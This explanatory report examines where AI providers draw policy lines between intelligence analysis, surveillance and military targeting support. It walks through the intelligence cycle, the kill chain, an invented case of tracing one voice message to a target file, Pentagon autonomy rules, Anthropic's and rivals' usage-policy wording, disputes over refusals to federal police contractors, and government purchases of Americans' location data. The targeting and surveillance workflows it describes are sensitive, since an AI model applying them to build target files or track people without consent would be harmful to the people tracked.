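# Where AI Providers Draw the Line Between Intelligence Analysis, Surveillance and Targeting Support

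## How intelligence, surveillance and targeting connect

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, from a small number of commercial companies. These companies, called providers, make the models or run the cloud services through which customers use them. Providers publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their products, and several want to sell to the military while staying out of some of its work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is willing to support analytical work but has ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes such weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human supervision.

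A provider in that position has to be able to tell the work it permits from the work it refuses. This is harder for single requests than for whole jobs, such as reading reports or bombing a building. "Translate this message" is worded the same whether the translation will go to a diplomat, into a file on a citizen, or to an officer choosing the night's targets. Whether a provider can draw a line between those uses depends on how armed forces organise the work, which they have described in public manuals.

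### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence staffs think of their work as a loop. A decision-maker asks a question, other people gather material and interpret it, and the answer usually prompts another question. Doctrines divide the loop into different numbers of stages. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has four: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. NATO's *AJP-2* has the same four and places analysis inside processing, alongside the collation and evaluation of reports. American doctrine treats analysis as a separate category and counts six in all, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025); the U.S. Air Force's *Intelligence* lists the last as evaluation and feedback. These differences are mostly in labelling, but they matter a little to anyone writing a usage policy, because a rule that permits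 "intelligence analysis" leaves open whether transcribing ten thousand phone calls is analysis or the processing that comes before it.

Direction means deciding what to find out. Staff identify what a commander or minister needs to know, rank the questions, and assign aircraft, listening posts or people to each. If a commander asks whether a militia is about to move, a language model can break that into questions that evidence could answer, such as whether the militia has bought fuel or its drivers have stopped going home at night. It can also draft the requests to the collectors.

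Collection means gathering information, for example by intercepting calls, photographing a road, paying an informant or buying a database. Agencies do most of this with antennas and cameras, and a model that only reads and writes text plays a small part. A model that can operate a computer can do more. Scientific American notes that Claude models released in early 2026 can navigate web applications and fill in forms with little oversight. An agency could therefore, in principle, have one go through websites and save what it finds.

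Processing turns the raw material that agencies collect into something an analyst can use. It includes transcribing recordings, translating the transcripts into English, and entering names, places, dates and phone numbers into a database. Language models may change this stage the most, because it is where agencies have run short of people. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that in the fight against terrorism "we were collecting a huge amount of information", but much of it went unused because there were too few analysts.

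Analysts judge what the material means. They link a name in one record to a number in another, look for patterns and breaks in them, weigh competing explanations and write an assessment that states how confident they are. A model can propose the links and draft the assessment. It can also look for patterns in far more records than a person could read, for example to work out someone's routine movements and contacts.

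Dissemination gets the result to whoever needs it. A commander wants half a page, a fellow analyst wants the sources, and an ally may receive a version without them. Language models can rewrite one report for all of these readers, which is ordinary office work. Sometimes the report goes to other software instead, such as a digital map that takes in a list of coordinates, and it is then much closer to being used to direct a weapon.

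### The targeting cycle

*JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint targeting, is the standard public account of how US forces pursue a target. It divides the work into six steps, often called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is part of a longer planning cycle that begins with the commander's objectives, and it applies both to targets planners picked in advance and to ones that turn up without warning.

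In the find step, staff detect something that might be a target and decide what to do about it. They start from earlier intelligence, such as a list of areas worth watching, and from the commander's priorities. They may send a detection to the next step, pass it to slower planning, keep it under observation, drop it or add it to the no-strike list. A language model can help by searching incoming reports for anything that fits the commander's priorities.

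Fixing means confirming what and where a possible target is, as accurately as an attack requires, and estimating how long the chance to attack will last. Much of this work is comparing sources, so a model can help, for example by matching a place name in a phone call to a village on a map. Tracking then keeps sensors on the target until the attack has had its effect. If the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again. A model can keep a running summary of the tracking reports and flag any that disagree.

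The fourth step is, confusingly, also called "target". If a target has turned up without warning, someone decides at this step whether to attack it. If planners picked the target in advance, staff use the steps to confirm, change or cancel a decision already made. Staff check the proposed target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the damage to whatever is nearby, match a weapon to the job and put options to the person with authority to approve. A model can look up the restrictions, assemble the file and rank the options, and its output is then close to advice on whom to kill. Engaging means sending the order and carrying out the strike. Assessing means taking a first look at the damage. A model can help compile the assessment from reports, and the assessment may end in a recommendation to strike again.

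The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as relying heavily on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and the target and engage steps as relying heavily on labour, forces and decisions. The first three steps are therefore largely intelligence work. An analyst who works out which house a caller was standing in has done "analysis" under one manual and contributed to a "fix" under the other. A provider that permits intelligence analysis without further restrictions therefore permits a good part of the targeting cycle.

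Even so, not all intelligence work is targeting. Many detections lead to no further action, and comparing sources can keep a clinic off a target list as well as put a building on it. For targets that appear without warning, the manual places the decision to attack in the fourth step, and a provider could draw its line there. That line doesn't work for planned targets, because a model that helps with the fix may be supporting an attack that somebody chose days earlier. Even for unplanned targets, the steps can run together. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, followed by a much shorter approval process.

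Large numbers of targets also make the boundary harder to maintain. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and Central Command said it was using AI tools to manage the data. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare an opening wave long beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how long they spent on each target. Someone still had to find, pinpoint and check them all, and a model can speed up that work.

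The 2018 manual may no longer be in force. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a software company's blog post that draws on a Bloomberg story of 25 June 2026, reports that the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April without releasing it. Under the reported doctrine, a commander would supervise AI target recommendations and hold a veto, rather than approve each engagement in advance as before. If this second-hand account is right, the six steps may well remain, but humans would do less of the fourth.

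### Three meanings of surveillance

In ordinary speech, surveillance means watching people systematically to learn what they do. Military manuals use the word more neutrally, for keeping sensors on a road or a stretch of sea as well as on a person, so surveillance can be a routine function in one document and a forbidden use in another. Legal definitions differ from both of these meanings. In arguments about AI, people use the word for three different activities: collecting data, watching one person over time, and searching data that an agency already holds.

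The American debate over phone records centered on the difference between collecting records and searching them. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, the US government defended its bulk collection of metadata (who called whom, when and for how long) on the ground that such data lacked the privacy protection of the conversations themselves. According to Scientific American, the debate at the time was about human analysts going through those records. Whatever the law allowed, analysts could examine only so much, and Votel's analysts left information unused. With a model that can query all of the records, a search may reach people whom no analyst would have had time to look at.

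Searching records can also have the same effect as watching someone. Suppose an analyst asks for every record of one phone number over six months, in chronological order, with locations. The result is a record of the owner's movements, even though nobody followed them, and the agency may have assembled it in a minute from data gathered for another reason.

How much a provider forbids depends on how it defines surveillance. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, takes the widest view. He told Scientific American that "in some sense" any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to look at is mass surveillance. Taken literally, that would cover a model sorting a captured archive of enemy supply orders, and it would leave a provider very little intelligence work to permit. The narrowest view counts only the collection of data. A provider that adopted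 it could forbid surveillance and still let an agency ask a model anything about data the agency already holds, and answering such questions is nearly all a language model would do in surveillance. Neither view looks tenable. A workable rule has to address searches as well as collection, and distinguish searches by whose data it is and what the searcher wants to know.

### One voice message

In an invented case, an army's listening post records a forty-second voice message in a regional dialect. A model transcribes it and translates it as "The cousin arrives on Thursday, and Karim should have the two trucks behind the old mill." The message could be about rockets, smuggled cigarettes or a wedding. The model has done processing, which hardly anyone would call targeting. But if it mistranslated the dialect word for "crates" as "trucks", every later step that relies on the translation will repeat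 the mistake.

Next the model extracts the details (Karim, Thursday, two trucks, the old mill) and compares them with earlier records. A Karim appears in eleven other messages, one of them from a phone that analysts associate with a rocket unit. An analyst asks for all eleven in date order. This is a search of existing data, and it produces a record of one man's dealings over several months, so at least two of the three meanings of surveillance now apply.

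With the model's help in drafting, the analyst reports with moderate confidence that Karim probably arranges transport for the rocket unit. The report goes to brigade headquarters and to an official who wants to know whether the unit is respecting a ceasefire. For the official, the process ends with this report, which is finished intelligence of the kind that agencies have always produced.

Someone at headquarters asks where the old mill is. The model compares place names in the messages with a list of local landmarks and returns two candidates, one of them 300 metres from a clinic. An analyst checks both against satellite photographs and settles on coordinates. A reader might first call the work targeting at this point, because the question has changed from what the message means to where Karim will be on Thursday, and the answer is a large part of what *JP 3-60* calls a fix. But a patrol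 planning to arrest Karim, or a drone crew planning only to watch him, would need the same coordinates.

Then an officer asks for a target file, with Karim's name, role, habits and location, the evidence for each, and the civilian buildings nearby. The officer submits it as a target nomination, a formal proposal to attack, so the file's purpose is now clear. Lawyers and a commander still have to approve the strike. Intelligence analysts often build such files, and the Joint Chiefs have long treated the work as dangerous in itself. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on target development, which warns that carelessness in this work can in extreme cases have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

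Readers will put the mark in different places. Those who look at form will put it at the nomination. Those who look at purpose may put it as early as the search for the eleven messages, if whoever ordered the search already had a strike in mind. The manual gives some support for this earlier point, since it has staff label something a "potential target" at the end of the find step, before they have confirmed its identity. The location estimate seems the best candidate for the first point of reasonable suspicion. Everything from there to the nomination is targeting support, meaning work that helps to find, identify, locate, rank or nominate a target without deciding on the strike or carrying it out. A ban on fully autonomous weapons covers none of this work, because people chose Karim and people will approve the attack. Asaro grants that this is human supervision of a sort, but adds that the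 humans still come to rely on the machine's choices and that how carefully they vet a target is a separate question.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

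The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version. The directive requires realistic testing, a legal review and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, nor do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects, or non-lethal, non-kinetic systems for use against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

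The directive's general standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles must fire too quickly for lengthy deliberation. But the phrase sets no minimum decision time or amount of evidence, and it does not settle whether one approval can cover fifty targets. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI now raises the question of when, and how often, a human has to take part at all. The Cove, an Australian Army site, cites the American standard alongside Britain's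 "appropriate human oversight", which uses the same adjective.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also imprecise. A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against such a formation, which scatters in the twenty minutes before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and a provider that had promised to stay out of autonomous weapons would have no clear answer either.

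The directive's scope matters more for language models than the vagueness of "appropriate". The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The software that found Karim is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. The directive allows even software inside a weapon, without senior review, to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank those already selected, as long as the operator decides which to engage. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in drone strikes. Some members of Congress want rules for the steps before engagement. A House defence bill would require guidelines for AI systems that support target development or recommend engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls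 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved its own proposals.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite, and asked what would offset them if the new text shortened testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or may have issued an update without releasing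 it; the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Either way, a provider that ties its own rule to the directive is relying on a document that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise without Congress, as an expert told Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Three routes from provider to user

Wherever a provider draws the line, its chance of noticing a breach depends on how the model reaches the user. The most direct route is the provider's own cloud, where a soldier's or analyst's request goes straight to servers that the provider runs. All the provider's safeguards apply on this route: the model's training, the filters and classifiers that screen requests, and the monitoring of accounts. In the case of Karim, the provider could in principle see one account move from translation to location to target file. On a classified network, that visibility depends on whether the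 government lets the provider's staff see the activity.

On another route, a contractor called an integrator, such as the software company Palantir, builds the model into a larger product for a government customer. The analyst works in the integrator's software, which writes the instructions to the model, attaches the data and displays the result. The model may receive the translation, the place names and the file as three separate jobs with nothing to connect them. Claude became available on a Palantir platform for data up to the "secret" level in late 2024, which by public accounts made it the first large language model on classified systems. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Scientific American reports. This route is widely used. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and planning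 tool, is in use in every US combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A customer can also run a copy of the model on its own hardware. The provider may supply the copy under contract, or the customer may download a publicly available model, in which case the provider may not know that the customer exists. Once the copy is in place, the provider is no longer involved in its use. The licence still formally applies, and the model keeps any tendency to refuse requests that it acquired in training until the customer retrains it. The White House memorandum encourages agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial AI, and allows them to customise models or build their own where a commercial product does not suit the mission.

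The same memorandum limits what a provider can do on the other routes. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A provider that found Karim's file in its logs could then object, but it could not simply switch the model off. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that when the Pentagon runs several companies' models side by side, each company also becomes less able to enforce its own usage policy, and the limits that apply in practice come increasingly from the government's procurement terms and network rules. They cite a classified agreement with Google, reported by Reuters in April 2026, that permits "any lawful government purpose" but also contains some restrictive language.

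## Published usage policies and their exceptions for governments

Most customers accept a provider's published usage policy without negotiating, and that policy is usually the only text outsiders can read. Anthropic's is the most useful to study because the company keeps superseded versions online, so readers can compare the 2023 wording with the 2026 wording. The rules became much more detailed over those three years. Since June 2024 they have also let the company agree different rules with a government, and this exception matters more to armies and spy agencies than all the detail in the rules.

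### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from 15 September 2023, dealt with military and police work in a few lines. Its section on deceptive content banned all users from tracking a person's location, behaviour or communications without consent. A separate list for businesses banned gathering information on a person or group to track, target or report on them. The examples were facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications".

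Anthropic did not define "battlefield management", which usually means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps direct them. Because the phrase appeared in a list about tracking people, it is unclear whether a map of tank positions with no names on it would have counted. The rule on weapons was clearer, and covered designing, marketing, distributing and using them. The policy also banned all police applications, except that American police could use Claude for office work such as summarising documents, for analysing data to find missing persons, and for other applications that did not impair civil liberties.

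Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, still prohibited battlefield management and predictive policing. It removed the reference to gathering information on groups and extended the exceptions for police beyond American forces. It also removed the verb "utilize" from the weapons rule, which now covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. On its own, that rule no longer prohibited using Claude to help fire a weapon, but a general ban on facilitating violence still did.

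In the same month, Anthropic announced contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons" stayed in place. At first the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

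Few people would object to any of those examples, but analysts have to locate units, follow commanders' movements and read their messages whether they are warning of an attack or preparing one. The announcement permitted the analysis and forbade the use of weapons, but did not mention compiling target files, which comes between the two.

The next revision, which Anthropic announced in *Usage policy update* (2025) on 15 August, concerned police use. The company said its exceptions for office tools and analysis had sometimes made it hard to tell what police could do. It promised clearer language and said that nothing allowed or prohibited had changed. Surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring remained restricted.

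A year later, Anthropic made a similar claim in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), presenting most of the changes as clarifications and saying that they drew on misuse it had observed in areas including weapons development and surveillance. The resulting *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Its surveillance and weapons sections are clearer than those in the 2024 version, but they also cover more.

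### The surveillance clauses in force

Anthropic's central clause forbids users to target or track a person, or the person's property, without that person's consent. Tracking might include monitoring someone's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. Consent is a sensible test for a shop or a dating app, but it hardly works for an intelligence agency, whose targets don't consent and would change their behaviour if asked. Read literally, the clause rules out nearly all intelligence work on identifiable people. It also applies to people of any nationality, including foreign military officers.

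The same clause applies whether the tracking happens in real time, on an ongoing basis or "through analysis of previously collected data". The 2024 text had no phrase like the last one, which covers analysis that a ban on collection alone would miss. In the invented case of Karim, the analyst who asked for all eleven messages in date order would have breached this clause despite collecting nothing new.

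Wittes (2026) argued for the opposite rule in *The Situation*, a column for the legal site Lawfare, while discussing Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance of Americans. Under that rule, a provider should keep its model out of covert data collection but let the government decide how to handle data it has lawfully acquired. A ban on analysis could prohibit harmless or even protective work, such as studying vaccination records or working out where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing.

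The current policy partly meets the objection because it exempts aggregated and anonymised analysis. It would allow a count of Americans in each district, but might not allow a list of their addresses. An agency would give up very little under Wittes's alternative, since language models do so little of the collecting.

Police face a further restriction. The 2024 policy barred Claude from making determinations in criminal justice, giving parole and sentencing as examples. Anthropic now forbids users to have it "make or suggest decisions" at any stage, from opening an investigation through arrest and prosecution to early release. This ban applies even if a person reviews the suggestion, whereas for loans, hiring and medical treatment, the policy allows AI recommendations as long as a qualified person with authority to change them reviews them and the person affected is told that AI was involved.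 An immigration agency could therefore have Claude recommend, subject to review, whether to grant someone asylum, but not whether to detain them.

The policy also lists "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as a forbidden form of tracking. It exempts legal research and analysis by police and courts, but no longer lists an exception for finding missing persons. As worded, it bans a detective's search of phone records for a kidnapped child, because the detective would be tracking someone without consent as part of an investigation. Anthropic probably did not intend this, given its assurance in 2025 that existing permissions would continue.

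Another clause bars users from building or improving the surveillance capabilities of a system designed for the forbidden uses. A programmer at a systems integrator could breach this rule by asking Claude to make a database search run faster, even without giving it any personal records, and Claude would be unlikely to detect the breach.

Anthropic's usage policy does not use the phrase "mass surveillance", but the company's help page on models that carry out tasks by themselves, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, does. The page forbids mass surveillance across several websites or platforms "to send communications or engage in any form of targeted actions". This wording leaves open whether an agent may watch thousands of people if nobody then contacts or acts against them. The page also forbids tracking people "without notification or consent", which could mean that notifying them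 is enough. That would be a weaker condition than the one in the policy.

### The weapons clauses in force

The weapons section first bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, and putting them on drones or other vehicles. It bans acquiring, selling or transferring conventional weapons only when this is illegal, so an army's purchasing office could apparently use Claude to compare bids for rifles.

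The clause that matters for targeting support forbids Anthropic's users to develop or operate software for the testing or operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Fire control is the work of aiming a weapon and timing its release. An engineer would probably take "targeting" to mean the part of a weapon that finds and locks on to its target, because the clause is about operating weapons. But the word could also mean what *JP 3-60* uses it to mean, which is the whole planning cycle, including work done long before anyone has chosen a weapon.

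Under the engineer's reading, a model that writes Karim's target file has not broken the clause, because a file doesn't operate anything. Under the manual's reading it has, and the model that pinpointed the old mill may have too. Other parts of the policy would prohibit both tasks anyway. The policy still lists battlefield management as a forbidden form of tracking, and it bans facilitating any act of violence against people or property, with no exception for lawful war. The ambiguity therefore makes little difference to an ordinary customer, but it matters for a military customer whose contract waives the tracking rules and keeps the weapons rules, which is roughly what the 2024 exceptions did.

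### The clause that lets Anthropic make exceptions

The sentence on governments in Anthropic's usage policy has not changed since June 2024. It says that Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards around the model are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The sentence does not name the customers, set a limit that no contract may cross, or commit Anthropic to publishing what it has agreed.

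There is a good case for such an exception for governments. Anthropic wrote its general rules for everyone who uses Claude, including stalkers, private detectives and companies that sell personal data. An intelligence agency has a mission set by law and, at least in a democracy, courts and legislators can examine its work. It would be absurd to require the agency to get a foreign general's consent before reading his intercepted orders. A strict rule with exceptions for customers the provider has examined protects the public better than one loose rule for everybody. In 2024 Anthropic also publicly described what it had allowed and much of what it had not.

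Anthropic's public usage policy applies unchanged to some government users. Its terms for customers who buy through Carahsoft, a company that resells software to federal agencies, require them to comply with the policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. An agency that has not negotiated other terms would be subject to the same tracking clause as private customers.

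The other reading is that the public text has become a poor guide to what governments may do with Claude. The government has its own addendum to the policy, which permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Someone who read only the tracking clause would conclude that spy agencies could make little use of the model. The versions of Claude built for government are also less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis, so the exceptions affect the model's behaviour as well as the contract.

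Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in March 2026 made clearer how far the exceptions can go. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company said it had worked with the Pentagon on modifying its usage restrictions but had always kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It described both as views that its usage policy had always conveyed. But neither limit appears by name in the 2023 or 2024 text, so readers could only infer them from much broader bans and could not tell from the published rules that these were the two the company would refuse to give up.

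The 2024 announcement was no firmer on this point. Anthropic introduced the foreign intelligence exceptions with the words "for example", so they were illustrations of what it might agree to, not a complete list. Its assurance that all other restrictions stayed in place was about those particular contracts. None of this shows that Anthropic has signed more permissive contracts in private, and its willingness to go to court over two restrictions suggests that it takes at least those seriously. Still, the second reading seems closer to the truth for military and intelligence customers, for whom the public policy is a starting point for negotiations.

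### The complaints of September 2025

An exception for one part of government did not extend to federal police agencies. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) cited two anonymous senior officials in the Trump administration. They said that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks that included the surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

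The refusals were a practical problem for the contractors because, the officials said, Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were in some cases the only leading models cleared for top secret work. The officials also suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and complained that the terms were vague enough for the company to interpret broadly. One objected that the policy amounted to a moral judgement about how police do their jobs.

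The evidence is thin because the officials were in a dispute with the company, the report did not describe any single request in detail, and Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor. Albergotti noted that the company's position was an old one, which suggests that the refusals did not result from the reworded policy that had taken effect two days before the story appeared. The complaint about vagueness is the most convincing, since the company had just admitted that its rules on police use were hard to follow. The report supports the suspicion of political bias only with the officials' word.

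Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cited an informed source as saying that government agencies were using Claude for national security, including cybersecurity, and that Anthropic's restrictions applied to domestic surveillance. A company representative added that intelligence agencies had their own version, ClaudeGov, which held a high-level federal authorisation for sensitive work. Police could still use Claude for the office and analytical tasks that the policy permitted. An intelligence agency could thus use Claude to study the communications of a suspect abroad, but the FBI could not use it to study those of a suspect in Chicago, even with a warrant.

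Whether that is defensible depends partly on what kind of product a model is. Albergotti compared it with ordinary office software, whose maker has no say in whether an agency's spreadsheet counts weapons or pencils. He also pointed out that an agency might pay for a model and then find that it could not use it as planned. That complaint is fair, but clearer terms before the sale would address it. The comparison is a weaker argument against having any limits, because a person still has to read a list of phone calls stored in a spreadsheet, while the provider of a model also supplies the analysis. Gizmodo replied to the officials that if a rule against domestic surveillance gets in the government's way, the public might reasonably ask how much domestic surveillance the government is doing.

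### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic's competitors loosened their public rules during the same period. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. By September 2025 its policy also prohibited the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to imply that police could monitor people with legal authorisation. OpenAI rewrote its rules in October 2025. The new text bars developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, and bars monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation. It also bars national security and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it, which gives the company much the same discretion as Anthropic's clause on governments.

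In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles, which are promises about what Google itself will build. The earlier principles included pledges not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The 2025 version replaced these with commitments to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's separate rules for customers, in the version dated December 2024, forbid tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allow Google to make exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm.

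Meta's announced policy conflicted with its published licence terms. In November 2024, the company announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, its family of downloadable models. The licence terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still prohibited use for military purposes, warfare and espionage, so a government user who read only the licence would have thought such work was forbidden. Because customers can run Llama on their own machines, Meta would also have had trouble detecting whether anyone else had violated the ban.

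### Rules by activity, customer, purpose and consequence

Nearly every clause in these policies depends on what the user does, who the user is, why they are doing it or what results. A ban on facial recognition, for example, restricts what the user does. Providers can enforce such rules fairly well because matching a face to a name looks much the same in the logs whoever asks for it. But the ban applies whoever the user is and whatever their purpose, so it stops a medic from identifying a dead soldier as well as a police officer from identifying a protester. It also doesn't cover other ways of identifying people. The officer could look for a phone that was in the square during the protest and then check which address it was at overnight.

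The foreign intelligence exceptions apply only to selected agencies. A provider can check who is signing a contract, even if it can't later see what happens on a classified network. But one agency may do several kinds of work. The FBI investigates both bank robberies and foreign spies, so approving or refusing the whole bureau would be wrong for part of its work. An approved analyst's assessment can also be passed to another office that draws up target lists.

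Anthropic prohibits users from compiling a dossier in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person it describes. A rule based on purpose comes closest to what most people would object to, because a biographer's notes and a stalker's may contain the same facts. But a model can take the purpose into account only if the user reveals it, and the user may lie or not know how the results will be used. The analyst who searched for Karim's messages could honestly have said the search was meant to check whether a ceasefire was holding, and an officer could still have put the results in a target file a week later.

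The policy forbids any police application that "violates or impairs the liberty, civil liberties, or human rights" of people. Whether an application breaks this rule depends on its consequences, so the rule can cover abuses that nobody thought to list. Taken literally, it also covers every lawful arrest, since an arrest always impairs someone's liberty, and the policy doesn't explain which impairments are acceptable. The harm also comes after the request, usually where the provider cannot see it, so a filter that screens prompts can do little to enforce the rule. The company could invoke it to end a contract once a court or a newspaper had established what the customer did.

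## Purchased data about Americans

US government agencies buy records of where Americans go and what they look at online without a warrant. They maintain that this is lawful and do not count it as mass domestic surveillance. Most people would probably use that phrase for records showing where a million Americans slept last year, even if an agency had bought them. The difference matters to AI providers because a contract that allows "any lawful use" lets an agency run a model over such records, and a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" may also let it do so if the agency's definition applies. Anthropic and the Pentagon reportedly fell out over this kind of data. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reported that the company would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material from foreign intelligence surveillance, but not for collecting and analysing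 bulk commercial data on Americans.

### From a phone to an agency

Location records often start with an app. For example, a weather app asks for the phone's position, the user agrees, and the developer passes the coordinates to a data broker, a company that gathers such records from many apps and resells them. Each record has a time, a place and an identifier for the phone. The records may not include the owner's name, but they can identify the owner by showing where the phone is every night and every weekday.

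Advertising supplies browsing records as well as location data. When a page with advertising space loads, software automatically auctions the space. Bidders may receive the phone's identifier, its location and the page being viewed, and they can keep this data even if they lose. According to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026), the government uses data from these auctions, which can link movements to particular devices even when sellers call it anonymous. Phone companies have also sold location data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with a regulator that wanted to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' locations, according to Techdirt's *location data*.

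Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) brings together several military data purchases that journalists and members of Congress have uncovered. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. In 2021, the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency was receiving phone location data that covered devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

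Civilian agencies also buy this data. Customs and Border Protection bought location data from a broker called Venntel. According to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, records that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2022 contained hundreds of thousands of location points. The group said these were a small fraction of what the agency could get. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of the FBI, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit to this, and testified that the bureau lawfully buys commercial information, which "has led to some valuable intelligence for us".

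Outsiders still know little about the scale of these purchases. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. The intelligence agencies have become slightly more open. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, published its first report on the subject in September 2026, with some figures on sensitive data and spending. Federal police agencies have published nothing equivalent, as Sherman (2026) complained in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*

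The prayer app gives a rough idea of how many Americans one purchase could cover. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) assumes that 1% of the app's 98 million users were Americans, which would be 980,000 people. If the true share were 0.1%, the figure would be 98,000. Downloads also overstate the number of people, since someone who replaces a phone may count twice, and the purchase may not have covered every user. But a buyer interested only in foreigners would still acquire records on many Americans, and each record would also suggest the owner's religion.

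### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police often need a warrant, which a judge issues if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For decades courts did not extend this protection to records that a person had given to a business. Police could get someone's bank statements from the bank, or a list of dialled numbers from the phone company, without it counting as a "search" under the amendment.

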